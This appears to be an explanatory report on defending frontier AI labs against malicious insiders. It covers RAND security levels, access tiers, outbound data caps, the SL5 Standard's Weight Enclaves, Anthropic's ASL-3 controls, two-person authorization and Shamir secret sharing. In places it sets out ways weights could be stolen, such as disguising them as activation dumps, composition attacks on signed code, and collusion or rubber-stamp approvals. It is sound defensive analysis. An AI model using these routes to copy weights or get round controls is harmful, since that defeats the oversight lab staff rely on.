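# Limiting staff access instead of vetting personal histories at AI labs

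## Two ways to limit what a malicious employee can do

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold files and know-how that rivals, criminals and foreign governments would want. Many employees need access to some of this to do their jobs. An insider is an employee who misuses legitimate access. Insiders include people placed in the job by a foreign intelligence service, people later recruited or blackmailed by an outsider, and people acting alone out of greed, grievance or conviction.

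A lab can limit the harm a malicious employee could do in two ways. It can vet people by checking their identity, history, ties and finances to judge whether they can be trusted. It can also limit each person's reach, meaning everything that one employee can read, copy or change without anyone else's agreement. A bank does both when it checks a cashier's past and puts two locks on the vault. AI labs have a particular reason to rely on limiting reach, because many of their researchers spent their early lives in places where an outside investigator can confirm very little.

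### What there is to steal

A lab's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, but RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

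Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's sequel on this second asset, reported that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Its example of what theft would mean is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its later behavior. A rival that obtained the method before its publication could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on, though it would not have gained a model to run. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to follow a training recipe would get little direct use from it but could still sell it.

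A lab can restrict access to model weights more easily than access to insights. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a large copy is easier to notice, and most jobs that use a model don't require reading the raw file. Insights are spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an employee could pass on some of the most valuable ones in a phone call.

### Who might try

RAND sorts attacks on a lab into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines five security levels to match. The levels in the 2024 report (SL1 to SL5) cover weights, and a parallel set in the 2026 report (ISL1 to ISL5) covers insights.

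| Class and level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | What the matching level promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops them |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Likely stops them |
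| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Likely stops most |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5, its highest security level. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND named them among the biggest risks to a lab at that level. RAND puts insiders in attacker class 3, with crime syndicates, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. An employee planted by a state is harder to defend against, because the state adds the insider's access to its own money and staff. RAND lists placing job candidates among the ways to steal weights, and each of its classes includes the capacities of the classes below, so such an operation belongs in class 4 or 5.

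These levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the first report and drew on a workshop of 20 for the second, and in both it compared their estimates with published cases. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

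### Four checks that share a name

People use "vetting" for four activities that reveal different information, and a private employer can carry out only some of them.

An identity check tests whether a person matches their documents. US law requires every employer to do a basic version by inspecting documents that show identity and permission to work. The check can catch someone using a stranger's passport, but not someone using a genuine passport that a government issued in a false name, and it does not test loyalty.

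In pre-hire screening, the employer or a firm it hires confirms degrees and earlier jobs, calls referees, searches court records and checks the name against government lists of sanctioned or restricted parties. This can expose an invented degree or a conviction, if the university or court responds. An employer can also ask about ties abroad. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, describes a review, already provided for in US arms-export rules, that covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial links. A company has few independent ways to check the answers. Screening is also harder in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, because an employer that commissions an outside investigative report must tell the candidate about the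 inquiry, obtain written consent and offer a copy. A candidate whom the lab suspects of spying could therefore ask to read the report.

A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after its own investigation, that a person may see classified information. Investigators can consult government records closed to employers, and the people who decide consider factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. A lab cannot simply order a clearance. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, mainly cover people who work for or on behalf of the federal government. Agencies may request investigations only from authorized providers, and must stop an investigation when the person no longer seeks such work. An agency may also grant temporary eligibility for classified material before the investigation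 is finished, once the first record checks have returned results.

Private and government checks may become less separate. In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum on national security listed personnel vetting among the kinds of help that agencies could offer willing AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation about access. That would give a private employer some of the benefit of a government investigation, but it would not make records in foreign archives easier to obtain.

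Monitoring after hire covers an employee's current conduct. Federal agencies enroll people in continuous vetting, which sends alerts when new information about them appears, and then reconsider whether to trust them. A private lab can log who opens which files on its systems and run software that learns an employee's usual pattern and flags departures from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such software, along with spot checks on staff, at level 3. This monitoring works equally well however much is known about an employee's past, but it misses someone who reads only what the job requires and repeats it in conversation outside work.

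### Unverifiable, false and suspicious histories

A personal history is unverifiable if an investigator cannot obtain its records or cannot trust them, whether or not the history is true. A history is false if evidence contradicts a claim in it, such as a degree from a university that never enrolled the person. A suspicious history may be entirely true and well documented, but the documents give a reason to doubt the candidate, such as a salary from a foreign military laboratory that the candidate left off the application.

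When a candidate's history can't be verified, the cause is usually outside the candidate's control. Some states will not confirm records to a foreign investigator, and wars or closures destroy archives. Former colleagues and teachers may answer under pressure from the authorities or out of fear for their families, so their praise or silence is weak evidence about the candidate.

A screening firm can report "nothing adverse found" in very different cases. That result is modest evidence in a candidate's favor if courts, employers and universities would have answered truthfully, and close to no evidence if they would not have answered at all. It can mislead if the state that keeps the records also planted the candidate, because that state can make the records look clean. A lab that treats every unverifiable history as suspicious penalizes truthful people for what their governments will not disclose,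 while a lab that treats such histories as clean is guessing.

### How many researchers this could affect

No workforce survey described here counts people whose histories can't be verified. The closest figures, on birthplace and education, show that US research relies heavily on people who spent part of their lives in other countries.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified 217 leading AI researchers in the United States from papers published between 2010 and 2021. Seventy percent were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and China (50 people) and India (14) were the most common places of origin. CSET recorded their affiliations as of September 2022. Most were late in their careers or retired, and about 74 percent had held university posts, so the 70 percent figure is a poor guide to the staff of a lab in 2026.

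Conference authors are a younger sample. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and treated the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 47 percent of authors worldwide at the 2022 conference had Chinese first degrees, up from 29 percent in 2019. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, which reported MacroPolo's numbers, says that 38 percent of those at US institutions in 2022 had Chinese first degrees and 37 percent had American ones, so about five in eight had earned their first degree outside the United States. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a sample of 867 authors and a margin of error of 7 percent, wider for subgroups, so the one-point gap between Chinese and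 American degrees is well within the margin of error.

The Economist has since repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2025. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that half of the researchers had begun their careers in China. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* reported that roughly 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China. China's share of world research has kept growing, while its share of the American workforce appears to have been flat since 2022.

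There is less evidence about the frontier labs. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 recruits. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. Eleven star hires are not a representative sample of the workforce, but many new researchers also come from abroad. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) put non-citizens at nearly half of those completing AI-relevant doctorates in the United States.

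All of these figures are rough stand-ins for the share of researchers whose histories can't be verified, which is the number a security team would want. A first degree from Toronto or London is easy to confirm. Counting by first degree also misses people who grew up in China and went to an American college, as Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* points out. Many researchers educated abroad also build up a record in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 41 of them in companies, and ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities. An investigator can check six years of American employment, taxes and addresses even when the earlier years can't be verified.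 The share of researchers whose histories are wholly unverifiable must therefore be far smaller than the share born or educated abroad. It is probably not negligible, though, and a lab that refused them all would turn away people its rivals would hire.

### The weak form and the strong form

The proposal to limit access has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a lab vets its staff and also limits their access. In the strong form, it limits access instead of vetting. The lab accepts that it cannot know who some of its employees are, and arranges the work so that it does not need to know.

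Both forms use the same methods. Access tiers give each employee only the level of access to weights that a task requires, a rule security staff call need-to-know. Multi-party authorization blocks a sensitive action until a second person approves it. Compartments divide research knowledge into sections, each with its own list of authorized people.

RAND's reports support the weak form. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that strict compartments at level 4 would confine even a planted operative to a single area of research. They add that such a person is still hard to detect, and they keep personnel checks, with screening of new hires from level 3 and government clearance or an equivalent for certain insights at level 5. They regard clearance as a more direct but imperfect defense against planted staff. Just Security's article also combines access controls with vetting that gets stricter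 as access grows. None of these works proposes the strong form.

There are still serious arguments for the strong form. Limiting staff access requires no knowledge of the person, so it works just as well when records are missing. It also protects against an employee who passed every check and turned malicious a year later, whom pre-hire screening could never have caught. A lab can also apply it to everyone, regardless of nationality.

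No lab can remove all staff access. Someone has to administer the servers, hold the encryption keys and repair the access system when it fails, and the lab must still decide whom to trust with that work. Experts disagree about how large this group has to be. Some of those RAND interviewed in 2024 insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorized access falls to something like the low tens. Others said such a deep cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

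## Access tiers for model weights

Most people at a lab need to use its models, but very few need the files that hold the weights. When an engineer asks a model for help with code, a server with the weights loaded computes the answer and sends only text back to the engineer's laptop. Sales staff, policy staff and many of the researchers who test a model's behavior can work the same way, so the lab can block their access to the files without taking away anything they use.

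Other jobs bring people closer to the weights. Training changes the weights, as does fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on narrower data. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Operations engineers copy the weight files between clusters of machines. Administrators manage the machines, the encryption keys and the software that controls access. Sorting staff by these tasks gives five tiers.

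| What the person can do | Who needs it | What a thief in this job could take | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query an internal model | Most staff | The model's answers, in bulk, to train an imitation | Personal logins, limits on volume, logs of queries |
| Launch training or fine-tuning jobs without opening the file | Researchers and engineers who build models | Details of the training method, and pieces of the weights if the job can write them somewhere readable | Only reviewed code runs, and its output goes to fixed places |
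| Read activations | Interpretability researchers | Saved activations, and pieces of the weights disguised as results | Analysis runs beside the weights, and only summaries leave |
| Copy raw weights | A few operations engineers | The whole model | A second person's approval, access that expires, caps on outbound data |
| Administer keys or the access system | Security and infrastructure engineers | The whole model, plus the means to let others in or hide the theft | Shared control of keys, hardware that shuts administrators out of the model's memory, logs they cannot edit |

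People in the last two rows are custodians, the few who can take part in operations on raw weights or on the keys that protect them.

Someone who can only query a model can still steal something useful, because a rival can train its own model on a large collection of the answers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists a model's outputs among the assets that need protection, partly for this reason. This kind of theft is slow, though, and produces only an imitation of the original model.

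People who launch jobs or read activations never open the weights file, but their code runs on machines that hold it. Someone dishonest could write a training job that copies weights into its progress log. Theft is harder to detect in interpretability work because the legitimate output is also a large set of numbers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 activations in each layer for every token, or a million numbers per token. Saving all of them for a million tokens, at one byte each, takes 1 TB. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters (learned numbers) take the same space at one byte each, so a reviewer could not tell the two apart by size.

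The tiers depend on the task, so one person may need a higher tier for an afternoon and a lower one for the rest of the month. Thiergart and colleagues instead assign five sensitivity levels to positions, from ordinary corporate access up to weight custodians. Position-based levels are simpler to run and suit vetting decisions, but a lab that used only these would leave people with access between the tasks that justified it.

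### Closing the paths to the file

The simplest measure is to keep weights only on a short list of servers and delete all other copies. A forgotten backup or an old test cluster has its own administrators, who can make their own mistakes, and a thief needs only one vulnerable copy. In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out non-binding plans, including research tools that work well without direct access to weights (Anthropic, 2026). Usability matters because researchers who find the approved tool too slow have a reason to ask for the weights.

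A lab can also cut the number of people with authorized access, the step on which RAND's experts disagreed. That number depends on how the lab defines authorized access. If access expires after each use, a lab might truthfully report that five people can copy the weights today, even though two hundred others are entitled to request access.

Expiring access is still a large improvement on standing access, under which an engineer who needed the file once can open it at any time afterward. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such system. An employee who needs weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An outsider who steals the employee's password when no grant is active can't use it to get the weights. Monitoring is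 also easier because each grant is a separate event with a stated reason. An insider with a plausible reason can still get a grant, and the lab's security then depends on what that person can do before it expires.

Code signing limits what researchers can run on the machines that hold model weights. After reviewing a program, the lab uses a secret key to attach a digital signature, and the machines run only programs whose signatures match. Changing one character of the program breaks the match. Researchers can still propose experiments, but they cannot run code that was altered after the review.

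Interactive coding would undo this protection. Many researchers work in notebooks, where they run each command as soon as they type it and choose the next one based on the result. In a notebook connected to the weights, a researcher could copy the file with a command that no one had reviewed. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ban interactive coding environments with access to the weights.

Signing is vulnerable to a composition attack, in which someone takes several operations that reviewers approved individually and runs them in an order that moves weights out. One proposed defense has the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved sequence. Another combines a whole workload into one fixed program and verifies that it leaks nothing. The task force lists as an open question whether either defense is feasible for ordinary training and research.

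### How much a cap on outbound data buys

A model's weights are much larger than its useful output, so a lab can limit all outbound traffic to a rate that is fast enough for text but makes copying the weights impractical. For example, a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is a 1 TB file, or 8 trillion bits. The time in seconds needed to copy it is 8 trillion divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

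| Outbound limit | Time for 1 TB to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | About 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | About 22 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | About 93 days |
| 100 kbit/s | About 2.5 years |

These times assume that the thief has the whole connection. A thief who hid inside normal traffic and used a tenth of a 1 Mbit/s line would need about two and a half years. The cap works well with expiring access, because a four-hour grant at 1 Mbit/s can transfer at most 1.8 GB, less than 0.2% of the file.

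Other assumptions can make the cap much weaker. A thief who accepted a somewhat degraded copy could round each number to half a byte and finish in 46 days. A small, 10-billion-parameter model would take 22 hours to copy. Thiergart and colleagues say the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and that otherwise the lab needs different controls.

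Legitimate work also uses up the allowance. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens a second. A lab running thousands of AI agents on research would exceed that. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the secure boundary, sending only aggregated results, or moving systems that use a lot of data inside the boundary. They also suggest having the protected model write only a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out.

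A network bandwidth cap does not stop someone from carrying weights out on a disk, so the lab must control removable drives and physical entry separately. The cap also does not protect algorithmic insights. A 100-kilobyte file describing a training method crosses a 1 Mbit/s line in under a second, so research knowledge needs its own compartments.

Anthropic introduced caps of this kind in May 2025 and described them as preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until a thief could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed, which implies that the first limits were not yet that low. Anthropic reported an immediate benefit from setting any limit at all, which was that it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

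### Weight Enclaves

The most detailed public design that combines these measures is the SL5 Standard, version 0.1 of which appeared in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that draws on security staff from frontier labs, government specialists and data-center operators. Its target is level 5, the highest security level in RAND's 2024 report. RAND mapped 38 attack vectors in working out its five levels, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that houses the project. The standard turns level 5 into specific requirements, written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security controls.

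The design has two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, which may link several buildings but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The inner one separates the Weight Enclaves from the rest of that network. These enclaves are isolated groups of machines, and only they hold the protected weights. All work that touches the weights directly happens in an enclave, including training, fine-tuning, answering queries and interpretability.

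A researcher who wanted to study a model's activations would write the analysis code outside the enclave, on the wider SL5 Network, where people can experiment fairly freely. The code would then be tested and signed, and the enclave's AI chips would check the signature before running it. The analysis would read the activations inside the enclave and reduce them to a result, which would leave over a connection whose speed the hardware limits. The researcher would never hold the weights or the raw activations. If the analysis had a mistake, the corrected version would be tested and signed again.

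Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap so that it holds even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the theft. Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to one another over a network. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could rule out training one model across several distant sites, a problem the task force treats as open. It mentions a speculative workaround of synchronizing training once a day by moving storage devices between buildings.

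The draft also gives no number for the cap, because the right figure depends on the size of the model and the attacker a lab has in mind. Its open questions include whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings, and whether chips with the required security features will be on sale in time. The aim is for labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology judged that current best practice falls short of level 5 and that labs will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. Weight Enclaves are therefore a specification for labs to build toward, and the draft offers no evidence about how one performs in use.

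The task force proposes enclaves in addition to vetting staff, not as a replacement for it. Custodians go through the deepest vetting that the task force thinks a private company can manage, and it doubts that this is enough without government help.

### What Anthropic has committed to

The SL5 draft's acknowledgments name Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Vijay Bolina, who formerly held that job at Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues caution that being named does not imply endorsement of the contents, so the two men's help is not evidence of what staff at either company can access. Anthropic's published documents are more specific, but describe only Anthropic.

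In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, without having determined that the model required them. The security part of ASL-3 consists of more than 100 controls. Besides the time-limited two-person access and the caps on outbound data, Anthropic restricted where weights may be stored, blocked unapproved software on staff computers and required extra reviews for some changes to code that handles weights or security. At the time, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles.

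Anthropic also limited which insiders these protections were meant to stop. It defined basic insiders as people with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights, and committed to building robust controls against them. Sophisticated insiders have persistent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic placed them outside the scope of ASL-3, along with any insider compromised by a state. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on permissions rather than skill, so it includes a careless engineer who can request access to weights but not a brilliant spy in the sales department.

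The exclusion had recently grown. Before May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's log of changes. Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision, but it matters a good deal here because the company claimed no particular level of protection against the people who could most easily copy a model.

Some of the controls do constrain those people. A custodian still needs a second person's authorization and is still subject to the outbound cap. Anthropic did not claim that this was enough, and its announcement listed better defenses against sophisticated insiders as future work. These descriptions of the controls also come from the company itself. It mentions outside audits, including one of its early ASL-3 design that produced suggestions for improvement, but the report does not include their findings.

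Anthropic sets out these protections in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, version 3 separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would need to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, keeps the existing ASL-3 protections among the company's own plans, and Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them.

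Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use that AI to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require strong internal compartments, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic also recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 by that point. It says it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own. The recommendation on malicious employees mainly concerns misuse of a model inside the company, so it would not by itself determine who may copy the weights.

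For the same stage, Anthropic's own plan relies more on monitoring people. The company intends to collect central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders. It also plans research projects on unusually strong security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not regard as hard commitments, Anthropic (2026) thought it plausible that its systems could automate AI research as early as the start of 2027. It aims to harden its internal systems broadly by July 1, 2027.

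The roadmap also offers evidence on whether isolation is practical. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security, explored the systems that would take longest to move to a network with no outside connection, and begun putting some of the controls into production. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort went into measuring lost productivity, and Anthropic did not build matching physical security. Serving answers from an isolated machine is also easier than isolating research, because the code changes less often and the output is mostly text.

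### Administrators

The access system limits what researchers can do, but administrators can change that system. Encrypting the stored weights does not help much against administrators, because an ordinary server must decrypt the weights into memory to use them, and whoever controls the operating system can read that memory. Administrators can also replace software, add themselves to a list of approved users or switch off a log. Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, had worked as a systems administrator.

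Specialized hardware can take away some of this power. Confidential computing techniques keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protection holds even if someone has compromised the operating system. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, notes that the report strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need level 4 or 5.

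In the arrangement that Thiergart and colleagues require, each AI chip has a secret identity key installed at the factory. When the chip starts, it measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement, so that anyone sending it weights can first check that it is a genuine chip running approved software. The weights are encrypted when they are sent. Before decrypting them, the chip blocks the server around it from reading its memory, and it encrypts anything sensitive again before restoring that access, so an administrator with full control of the server would see only encrypted data.

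Chips on sale in early 2026 did not fully do this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, whereas they want the AI chip to enforce it alone. Commercial products are also not designed to protect against attackers who physically tamper with the hardware, which an employee in the data center might be able to do. To limit physical access, the draft allows only custodians to enter the protected area without an escort and requires two authorized people to be present at all times. Better chips will take years because manufacturers have to design these features in before production begins.

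Hardware would also shift some trust to other people. Someone at the lab holds the key that signs approved code. The chips accept only firmware (their lowest-level software) that the manufacturer has signed, so a malicious employee at the chipmaker could help someone reach the weights. When a lab runs its models on rented machines, it also places some trust in the cloud company's administrators. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections and approval for access to model deployments, but relies on them to apply those controls to their own staff.

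A lab can limit what one administrator can do by splitting the power to change the access system. Requiring extra reviewers for security code helps only if no single administrator can switch off that requirement. Exceptions need the same treatment, because staff who handle emergencies usually have some way around the normal rules. In its 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic listed resolving and reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

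## Requiring two or more people to approve sensitive actions

Even with access tiers, a few custodians can copy a whole model or change the system that protects it. Multi-party authorization, also called dual authorization or two-person control, requires a second person to approve these actions.

### From request to log entry

Suppose an engineer needs to copy a model's weights to a new cluster. The engineer files a request that names one exact action, such as copying a particular file from cluster A to cluster B, once, before 6 p.m. that day. A request for "access to the weights for maintenance" would be too broad, because the approver would be agreeing to anything the engineer chose to do with that access.

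The system sends an engineer's request to an approver who had no part in preparing it and does not report to that engineer. The approver needs to see the command itself, since the engineer's summary could be wrong or dishonest. The system can tie the approval to a fingerprint of the command, a short number computed from its text. Any later edit, such as a new destination, changes the fingerprint and cancels the approval.

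After approval, the system makes the copy, and the engineer never handles the file. If approval gave the engineer a password or an open connection instead, the engineer could copy the file twice or send it somewhere else. The controls Anthropic described in 2025 appear not to meet this standard, because the second person authorizes temporary access rather than a single command.

The system records the requester, the approver, the command and the result in a log that neither person can edit. This gives approvers a reason to read each request, because the log would show that they had approved a theft.

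The US government's standard version of this control is AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. It requires two authorized people to approve an action before it executes, but each organization chooses which actions the rule covers. A lab could therefore meet AC-3(2) by requiring two people to approve deleting a backup, even if one person could copy the weights alone. A useful list for an AI lab would include moving weights, signing code that will run beside them, raising the outbound cap, granting someone access, switching off a log, and editing the list itself.

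### Two people in a room

Approval software can only block actions that pass through it, so it can't stop an employee from opening a server and removing a disk. For physical access, a lab can require two authorized people to be present, so that each can see what the other does.

A witness is weaker protection against misuse of a computer, because someone standing beside an administrator may not notice or understand one harmful command among fifty. A lab that protects model weights therefore needs a second person to be present for work on the hardware and to approve commands before they run.

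### Splitting a key

A lab can also divide a secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights, so that no one person has it. If each custodian had a full copy, any of them could act alone, but if there were only one copy, losing it could mean losing the weights. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved this with a threshold scheme, in which any *k* of *n* people can recover a secret and any smaller group learns nothing about it. Physical locks are impractical for this. Shamir cites a puzzle in which a cabinet must open only if at least six of eleven scientists are present, which requires 462 locks and 252 keys for each scientist.

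A small example shows how his method works. Say the key is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line, f(x) = 7 + 3x. The line's value at x = 0 is the key. Each custodian receives the value at a different point:

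- Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10.
- Custodian 2 gets f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2.
- Custodian 3 gets f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can calculate its value at x = 0. A line changes by the same amount at every step, so its value at 0 is twice its value at 1, minus its value at 2. Custodians 1 and 2 compute 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Custodians 2 and 3 compute 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Between custodians 1 and 3, the value changes by −5 over two steps. That is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so the value at 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

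Custodian 1 knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. A key of 0 would fit with a slope of 10, and a key of 4 would fit with a slope of 6. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so custodian 1 has learned nothing about the key. A guess would be right one time in eleven here, but real keys are too large to guess. To require *k* people instead of two, Shamir replaces the line with a curve that has *k* − 1 random coefficients, and it takes *k* points to determine such a curve.

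Because recovering the key takes two of the three shares, the lab can lose one share and still recover the key, and a thief who steals one share learns nothing about it. The lab can also replace the shares without changing the key by drawing a new line. With f(x) = 7 + 5x, the shares become 1, 6 and 0. A thief who took custodian 1's old share and later custodian 2's new one would compute 2 × 10 − 6 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, the wrong key.

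The scheme is vulnerable at two points. The first is during setup, when, in the simplest arrangement, one person has the whole secret. The Joy of Cryptography, a textbook, calls this person the dealer and notes that there are other ways to share a secret. The second is when the custodians combine their shares, because the full key then exists on some machine. In Shamir's example of a company that signs checks, a device builds a temporary copy of the signing key from three executives' cards and later destroys it. A dishonest administrator who controlled such a device could keep the key. In later methods, known as threshold cryptography, each holder does part of the calculation with their own share, so nobody has to assemble the key.

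| Method | What one employee cannot do alone | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party authorization | Run a listed command | Actions outside the system, such as removing a disk |
| Two people present | Handle protected hardware unobserved | Commands that the witness does not notice or understand |
| Split key | Decrypt or sign with the protected key | What the holders do once they have combined their shares |

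### What the SL5 Standard adds

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) adopts the dual-authorization control AC-3(2) and requires at least one custodian to take part in authorizing any operation on weights. It calls for a technical mechanism to enforce this, either a split key or an approval workflow. With an approval workflow, the lab has to trust the administrator who controls the software, because that person might forge a colleague's consent but cannot forge a missing key share.

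Thiergart and colleagues say that dual authorization is especially important because of "the limitations of private-sector vetting against sophisticated adversaries". But the rule still depends on vetted custodians. The lab interviews candidates for the job and their references, repeats the screening every 13 months and monitors custodians' work intensively.

The draft requires only one of the two participants to be a custodian, so the other may have had less screening. If the custodian is malicious, the lab depends on a colleague who may also know less about weight operations. Requiring two custodians would remove this weakness but enlarge the group the lab is trying to keep small.

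Shamir's method can enforce this kind of rule by giving some people more shares than others. If the threshold is three shares, and each custodian holds two while everyone else holds one, a custodian and one colleague could act together, but so could three colleagues without a custodian. To prevent this, the lab would have to give shares to no more than two people who are not custodians.

The draft is stricter about Red Zones, the physical areas where protected information may be present. The two-person presence rule applies there at all hours. Vendors and even staff at the second-highest sensitivity level need a custodian to escort them continuously, and the lab logs everything they do. If a Red Zone needed staff around the clock, each post would take 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Two posts would take at least nine people per site, before allowing for holidays or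 illness. A lab with several sites could soon exceed the low tens of people with authorized access that some of RAND's experts thought was the limit.

### Four ways the method fails

Someone who has approved two hundred honest requests may approve the next one without reading it. To prevent this, a lab can first ask for approval less often, by automating harmless requests and keeping human approval for a short list of serious ones. It can also limit how many requests each person handles in a day and require approvers to write a sentence on what the action will do. Planting false requests tests whether approvers are reading. Someone who reads only half the requests and approves the rest unread has a 99.9 percent chance of approving at least one of ten planted ones. If a lab's approvers never reject a request, they may not be reading them.

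Collusion defeats the rule more directly. The Missouri Office of Administration's guideline for state agencies, *Separation of Duties*, states the usual premise that two authorized people are much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone. This is plausible for ordinary fraud but less so if a foreign state placed or recruited both people. The guideline recommends that agencies too small to divide a task compensate with more personnel security and auditing. It therefore treats vetting as a substitute for splitting duties, while the strong form proposes the reverse.

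NIST advises organizations to consider rotating approval duties. A lab can also have the system pick the approver at random, preferably from another department. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, notes that organizations often split duties between groups to keep the people involved independent. If one of 20 possible approvers is an accomplice, a requester has a 5 percent chance of drawing that person, but the chance rises to 64 percent over 20 draws if the requester can keep withdrawing and refiling. The system should therefore send a refiled request to the same approver and report repeated withdrawals.

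Requiring three people makes a conspiracy harder, as in Shamir's check-signing example, where a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Requiring more approvers also gives each one more power to delay or block legitimate work, and Shamir warned that individual vetoes can paralyze a group. The *k*-of-*n* design reduces this problem, because a lab can require three approvals from a pool of seven without needing any particular person. The lab also has to stop one person from posing as two, so each approver needs a separate physical key, and nobody who can create accounts should be able to approve requests.

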